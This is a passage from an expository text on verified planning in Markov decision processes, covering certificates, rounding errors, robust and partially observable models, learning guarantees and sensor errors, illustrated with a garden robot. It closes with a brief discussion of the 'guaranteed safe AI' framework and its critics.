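Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz tested a prototype on models with up to 14,727 states. For goals about reaching or avoiding states, solving the linear program for a certificate took about half a second or less on average. Building the linear program took longer, up to 72 seconds on average for one model. Storm answered most of the queries in under 0.1 seconds, but its algorithm produced no certificate. In their 2025 paper, Baier and colleagues modified that algorithm to produce one. When no policy meets the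 thresholds, the weights and the bound are essentially a by-product of running the algorithm. When some policy does, producing the certificate also requires computing that policy's expected visits.

The same numbers can help explain a result, because they identify a part of the MDP that is enough on its own to prove the claim. A mixed-integer program can search for the smallest such part. For one network protocol, Baier and colleagues found a part with only 0.6% of the states. However, many of these searches reached the five-minute time limit, and for some claims the smallest part was the whole model.

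A cruder test, which needs no certificate, is to check that each computed policy scores at least as high under its own weights as every other known policy. Eight of the ten policies that Rahmani and colleagues list for the weak order pass this test against the other nine. The remaining two fall short by less than 0.0003, which rounding to three decimals can explain. A clear failure would have proved an error, but passing shows only that none of the ten dominates another.

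### Goals about runs that never end

For patrols and other endless tasks, the checker must also confirm what the robot can do forever, which the 2025 certificates of Baier and colleagues cover. To prove that a set of states is an end component, the solver picks one state as a centre and gives every state two numbers. One decreases along a path to the centre, and the other decreases backwards along a path from the centre. Together they show that the robot can get from any state to any other without leaving the set. For Bob's walled garden, this would confirm that the robot can keep returning to both beds. More numbers show that no larger end component exists.

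It is harder to prove that the robot cannot satisfy certain goals together, because the certificate has to rule out every combination of acceptance conditions and can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Baier and colleagues show that deciding whether a suitable end component exists is NP-complete, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely to be available in general.

In the experiments, certifying the maximal end components added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of the models. The exceptions had more than 15 million states or very many components. For complete queries with several goals, certification often no more than doubled the running time, though a few cases took far longer. All calculations used exact fractions. PRISM can answer such queries without a certificate, while Storm does not support them.

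### How rounding can reverse a lexicographic choice

With weighted sums, a tiny numerical error usually causes only a tiny loss, measured by e/w_i. With lexicographic optimisation, a tiny error can cause a large loss on the second goal, because that goal is ignored unless policies tie exactly on the first.

Suppose route X can achieve goal 1 in two different flower beds, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise achieves nothing. Route Y achieves goal 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise achieves goal 2. The routes tie on goal 1, so Y is the right choice. In double-precision arithmetic, however, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than the stored value of 0.3, so the algorithm deletes Y as inferior and returns X. Because of an error in the seventeenth decimal place, the returned policy is dominated and Bob loses a 0.7 chance of achieving goal 2.

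Treating values within 10⁻⁶ of each other as tied would keep Y, but small losses on goal 1 could again add up over a run. Two-sided bounds are safer for deletions, since the algorithm can delete an action once its upper bound is below another action's lower bound. But the intervals for two tied actions overlap however narrow they become, so confirming an exact tie requires exact arithmetic.

Similar trouble arises when the best policy only just meets a threshold. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a form of value iteration for nested safety requirements, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot always keeps at least an even chance of avoiding the bird". Its guarantee of finding a policy whenever one exists assumes that some policy would still succeed if every threshold were slightly higher. If Bob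 demands exactly the best achievable probability, he should use an exact solver or lower the threshold slightly.

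## When the model is wrong, unknown or partly hidden

Every guarantee so far is about the model. If the chance of rain in Bob's garden starts at 0.3 but the model has it starting at 0.2, a certificate for the policy is still valid, because it proves a fact about the model. But the robot will not achieve the certified probabilities. Tumova and colleagues note that the perfect models many synthesis methods assume do not exist in practice, and that robots often observe only part of their surroundings. The guarantees a planner can still give depend on which part of the model is wrong.

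### Probabilities known only within bounds

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A robust MDP is more general. For each state x and action a, it has an uncertainty set P(x, a) of possible distributions over next states. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case, as if an opponent picked a distribution from the set after each action. If every run ends, the best expected score that the robot can guarantee satisfies

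V(x) = max over a of the min over p in P(x, a) of the sum over x′ of p(x′) × V(x′).

This max-min equation is the value iteration equation with a minimum added. For intervals, the minimum is easy to find. Each next state first gets its lowest allowed probability, and the remaining probability then goes to the states in order of increasing value, up to each state's upper limit.

Suppose we know only that the robot's chance of getting from the tulips to the daisies in the miniature garden is between 0.5 and 0.7, and that its chance of reaching the tulips from the start is between 0.55 and 0.65. The battery fails correspondingly more or less often. In the worst case, policy B's chance of p1 satisfies x = 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.2x, so B guarantees p1 with a probability of only 0.34. The original model gave 0.45, and the best case is 0.57.

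Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, compute exact worst-case probabilities for all ω-regular goals, including patrols. For a fixed deterministic memoryless policy, a linear program over expected visits does this in polynomial time. If the robot visits a state y times on average and moves from there to a certain next state f times on average, a transition probability between 0.5 and 0.7 becomes the linear constraint 0.5y ≤ f ≤ 0.7y. To find the best policy, their algorithm repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. The algorithm scaled much better than an explicit translation into a stochastic game on two benchmarks where actions have many possible results. The translation was faster on a frozen-lake benchmark, where actions have few possible results.

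Several objectives at once are harder. Ohlmann and colleagues list multi-objective reachability as solvable in polynomial time when the probabilities are exact. With intervals, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is PSPACE-hard, and their own algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Small models are still practical. One of their examples is a robot with noisy motion that has to reach a target past obstacles, modelled with 204 states and four actions in each. They computed policies for three points on the trade-off between safety and distance:

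| Guaranteed chance of reaching the target | Limit on expected distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | takes a long route through open space |
| 0.90 | 45 | chooses at random between caution and risk |
| 0.66 | 25 | goes through a narrow passage |

Every experiment took a few seconds on a laptop, and 500 simulated runs of each policy agreed with the bounds.

However, the algorithm as printed can overstate what a policy guarantees. It evaluates all objectives under a single choice of probabilities, the one that is worst for their weighted sum. Suppose an action leads to x or y, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With slightly more weight on y, the worst choice is 0.6 for x and 0.4 for y, so the algorithm can accept a requirement of at least 0.6 for x and 0.4 for y, even though the probability of x may be as low as 0.4. Evaluating the finished policy separately for each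 objective, under the probabilities worst for that objective, would reveal the error.

### One wind, many states

The max-min equation lets the opponent choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Uncertainty sets that allow this are called rectangular, and they can be too pessimistic when a single unknown affects several states. Suppose the wind blows either east or west all day. In an east wind, the robot's first hop succeeds with probability 0.9 and its second with probability 0.5. A west wind swaps these probabilities. The robot therefore completes both hops with probability 0.45 in either wind. A rectangular model also allows 0.5 for both hops, which lowers the guaranteed probability of completing them to 0.25.

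Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the link between states is kept, finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even for two candidate models. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) therefore enlarges a linked set until it is rectangular. The enlarged set still contains the unknown MDP, so the guarantee still holds, though it may be weaker than necessary.

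Another way to reduce pessimism is to minimise regret, the largest gap in performance, across the candidate models, between the chosen policy and the best policy for each model. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that minimising regret is NP-hard and coNP-hard even with rectangular sets.

A policy with the best worst case can still be clearly worse than another policy. In an example by Grand-Clément, one policy earns 1 in both of two candidate models, while another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Both have a worst case of 1, so a solver may return either. As with thresholds, a final step that maximises the total across the models avoids returning the worse policy.

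### How a small error can reverse dominance

Suppose route X ends in p1 with probability 0.301 and otherwise in p4, and route Y ends in p1 with probability 0.300 and otherwise in p2. Under the model, X is undominated because it has the higher chance of p1. But if that estimate is 0.002 too high and the true chance is 0.299, Y dominates X by a wide margin, since X ends in p4 in about 70% of runs and Y never does.

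Positive weights limit how much errors in the model can matter. Let the weights add up to 1, and let η be the most that these errors can change any policy's weighted sum. If a policy has the highest weighted sum in the model, w · v, then its true sum is at least w · v − η, and no other policy's true sum is above w · v + η. Its true sum is therefore at most 2η below the best achievable. By the same calculation as for certificates, no other policy can beat it by more than 2η/w_i on objective i without doing worse on another objective.

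To estimate η, suppose the model misstates the probability of any event by at most ε at each step. One can then pair the model's runs with real ones so that they diverge with probability at most ε at each step. The full garden takes at most 12 steps, so η is at most 12ε. For ε = 0.001 and equal weights on three objectives, the largest possible gain is 2 × 0.012 × 3 = 0.072. Equal weights would not have selected X, because its weighted sum is 0.301 and Y's is 0.533.

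### Errors that never stop adding up

The bound grows with the length of the run, so it is useless for runs that never end. Suppose a patrolling robot crashes with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step, but the model leaves out crashes. The robot stays safe forever with probability 1 in the model, but the true probability is 0, because (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ approaches 0 as n grows. Yet the robot survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999, and a million steps with probability 0.37.

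Estimating the probabilities carefully cannot prevent this jump, because any error above zero causes it. Interval MDPs, as Hahn and colleagues define them, do not help either. They give each possible transition a range that excludes 0 and each impossible one a probability of exactly 0, so they cannot represent a crash that may or may not be possible. More general uncertainty sets can represent such a crash, and the worst case is then 0.

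That answer is correct but no use for planning. A robot that crashes once in a million steps and one that crashes once in ten both have probability 0 of staying safe forever, so a planner that maximises this probability could choose either. Bob should use a finite horizon instead, such as the chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The product then needs a step counter, which makes it up to 1,000 times larger, but small errors in the model again have small effects.

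### Learning in an unknown world

Sometimes the robot has no model and must learn how the world behaves by trying things. (Learning what the user wants is a separate problem.) The usual standard for these learning algorithms is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses ε and δ, and after a limited number of samples the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy that is within ε of the best. The limit on samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

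Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal has a PAC algorithm exactly when the first H steps of any run, for some fixed H, determine whether the run satisfies the goal. Their argument uses two worlds that are hard to tell apart. In the garden version of these worlds, the robot stands at a junction and must eventually reach the tulips. In the first world, going left leads to the tulips with probability p, going right leads into a pond with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. In the second world, left and right are swapped. In either world, always choosing the correct direction reaches the tulips with probability one, and always choosing the other direction never reaches them.

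Until the robot has left the junction, it can only guess. With N attempts, the chance of leaving is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, the robot has only about a 0.001 probability of discovering the difference in a million attempts. More attempts would help in this world, but for any fixed number of attempts there is another world where p is too small for them to be enough. The goal "never enter the pond" has the same problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also proved that some LTL goals have no PAC algorithm.

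Several restrictions make a guarantee possible again:

- **A time limit.** "Reach the tulips within 100 steps" is learnable, because a p of one in a billion then hardly affects the best achievable value. Bob's original goals are also safe, since the battery ends every run after 12 steps.
- **Known structure.** If the robot knows which transitions are possible, it can tell the two worlds apart without trying anything. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* cites a PAC algorithm that uses this assumption.
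- **A lower limit on p.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, about 460 attempts are enough to leave the junction with probability 0.99.
- **One more number about the MDP.** *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lets the number of samples depend on an extra parameter, roughly how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour.
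- **A different kind of objective.** Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that an algorithm exists if a program can approximate a run's value ever more closely from longer and longer beginnings. "Eventually tulips" fails this test, because two runs can agree for a million steps and still have values of 0 and 1.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) plans for the worst case in a set of models that contains the true one, so its guarantee holds without exact knowledge of the probabilities. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, train policies for LTLf goals in games with unknown probabilities. They measure how often the trained policies satisfy their goals on fresh runs, rather than assuming that training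 succeeds.

### Goals turned into discounted rewards

Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. To use them for a temporal goal, a designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of every run that satisfies the goal. If all runs have the same length, discounting does not change how policies rank, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same factor. If runs can end early, a policy's discounted value is the average over all runs of γᵀ for a success and 0 for a failure, where T is the length of the run. Adalat and colleagues point out that this favours early success.

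Suppose one policy reaches the tulips in 2 steps with probability 0.60, and another in 12 steps with probability 0.65. With γ = 0.99, the first has a value of 0.60 × 0.99² = 0.588 and the second has 0.65 × 0.99¹² = 0.576. The algorithm would choose the first policy, although the second is more likely to succeed.

Discounting can reverse Bob's ranking of outcomes. In the full garden, p1 takes at least 12 steps, while the robot can reach the tulips in seven and end its run there with p3. If the reward is 1 for p1 and 0.6 for p3, and γ is 0.9, then the discounted value of p1 is at most 0.9¹² = 0.282 and that of p3 is 0.6 × 0.9⁷ = 0.287, so the learned policy would stop at p3 even if it were certain to achieve p1 by continuing.

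Adalat and colleagues show that, for runs of at most H steps, the discounted value is within ξ of the true probability if γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H). For ξ = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.9992 for 12 steps and 0.99999 for 1,000. They note that γ = 1 removes the bias when runs are sure to end.

When runs have no time limit, no single discount factor γ guarantees the best policy in every MDP. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the known translations from LTL to discounted rewards preserve the best policy only if their parameters suit the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. It also reports that algorithms based on these translations have still worked well in practice.

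### How many runs a check needs

A finished policy is easier to check than to learn. Let it run n times, independently, and count how often it achieves an objective. Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For m objectives, the chance that at least one frequency is off by more than ε is at most m times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

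n = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the weak order's three objectives, each to within 0.01 and all at once with 99% confidence, takes ln(600)/0.0002, or 31,985 runs. The same runs can be used for all three because the argument does not require the objectives to be independent. A single objective would take 26,492 runs, so the other two add about a fifth. For ten unranked outcomes, the strong order compares 1,022 sets, and estimating all of them to the same accuracy and confidence takes only 61,140 runs.

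An error of at most 0.05 takes 1,280 runs, an error of at most 0.01 takes 32,000, and an error of at most 0.001 takes 100 times as many again. Bob might manage 1,280 flights but not 32,000. Replacing the flights with a simulator would check the policy against another model instead of the garden.

A the selected policy must be tested on new runs, because when a designer tries many policies and keeps the one that did best, its score on the original runs is partly luck. Adalat and colleagues evaluated each selected policy on 1,000 new runs for each of five training attempts. In one game, an agent had to have at least a 0.8 probability of collecting an apple without being hit by a rival's beam. The average estimate was 0.817, but its interval ran from 0.774 to 0.860, so the test did not show whether the agent met the requirement.

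Sampling gives weak evidence about rare disasters. If a robot never crashes in 32,000 runs, we can be 99% confident only that its chance of crashing is below about 1.4 in 10,000 per run.

### States the robot cannot see

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the robot does not see the state. After each action it receives an observation whose probability depends on the state, and its policy can use only past actions and observations. These determine a belief, which gives the probability of each state. Suppose the robot can hear the bird but not see it, and the bird is in the next cell with probability 0.2. The robot hears song with probability 0.9 if the bird is there and 0.3 if it is not. If it hears song, the probability that the bird is there rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

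If the robot cannot tell whether it has pollinated the tulips, it does not know the preference automaton's state either, so its belief must cover pairs of MDP states and automaton states.

An MDP has finitely many states, but a POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs. When runs have no length limit, some questions that are easy for MDPs are undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case.

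| Does some policy ... | MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| reach a target with at least a given probability below 1? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| reach a target with probability one? | polynomial time | exponential time |
| achieve □◇φ with probability one? | polynomial time | exponential time |
| achieve ◇□φ with probability one? | polynomial time | undecidable, unless the policy has finite memory |

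Dominance is also undecidable. Suppose one action ends the run at once, in p1 or p4 with equal probability, and another leads into a POMDP where every run ends in p1 or p4. The first action is undominated exactly when no policy in the POMDP reaches p1 with probability above one half, and no program can decide in general whether such a policy exists.

Because Bob's battery lasts only 12 steps, a planner can in principle avoid this obstacle by treating every history of actions and observations as a state. This gives an ordinary finite MDP, so the proof that Pareto optimal policies are undominated applies. The difficulty is the MDP's size, since five actions and two possible observations at each step give 10¹² histories of length 12.

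Preference methods for POMDPs are more limited. Researchers have extended lexicographic planning with tolerances to POMDPs with several reward functions, but nobody seems to have published a POMDP method that handles partial orders over temporal goals without listing histories.

### When the labels are wrong

The automaton reads labels, which on a real robot come from sensors and can be wrong. Suppose each attempt to pollinate the tulips works with probability 0.7, and the detector reports success after every successful attempt but also after 20% of failed ones. The robot keeps trying until the detector reports success. This policy pollinates the tulips almost surely in the model, where the labels are always right, but the probability on the real robot is only 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.92.

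Planning can make such errors more common. Suppose Bob's fence has tulips painted on it, the detector always classifies them as real, and the robot has learned its labels from the detector. In the robot's model, flying to the fence achieves p3 with certainty. A planner designed to achieve p3 will therefore choose the fence over the real bed, where the wind and the bird can interfere. The robot will never pollinate a tulip, even though the solver, the certificate and the proof can all be correct.

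If the probability that all the detector's labels in a run are correct is at least 1 − ε, then each outcome's probability is off by at most ε. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of error at each of 12 steps, ε is about 0.11. The error rate must be measured on runs of the chosen policy, because a detector that is right in 99% of random photographs of the garden may still be wrong every time the robot visits the fence.

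The same warning applies to checks by simulation or test flights. If the faulty detector also judges the 31,985 runs, their results will closely match the wrong number, so a person or a different sensor should check at least some of them. Modelling the detector's report as an observation and the true fact as part of the hidden state is more accurate, but it turns the MDP into a POMDP.

### Guaranteed safe AI

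*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* presents its method as a contribution to trustworthy AI. It cites Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who argue for provably safe systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who propose a framework called guaranteed safe AI. In that framework, a world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The MDP, the ranked formulas and the certificate play similar roles in preference-based planning.

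The case for the framework is that a proof covers every situation in the model, not only those someone has tested. As with certificates, checking the proof does not require understanding the system that produced it, which matters most for systems too capable or too complicated for people to inspect.

Critics object that the world model is the weak part. Engineers can measure wind and battery life in a garden, but nobody knows how to list the relevant states of a society or an economy, let alone put bounds on the transitions between them. A proof does not protect against effects the model leaves out, such as the crash with probability 10⁻⁶ or the painted fence.

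Supporters can reply that the model can be a set of possibilities wide enough to contain the truth, as in a robust MDP, and that an AI system can be restricted to tasks for which such a set exists. But a wider set gives weaker guarantees. If the modeller can say only that an unlisted accident has at most a 1% chance of happening at each step, no proof can guarantee more than a 0.89 chance that Bob gets through his 12 steps without one.
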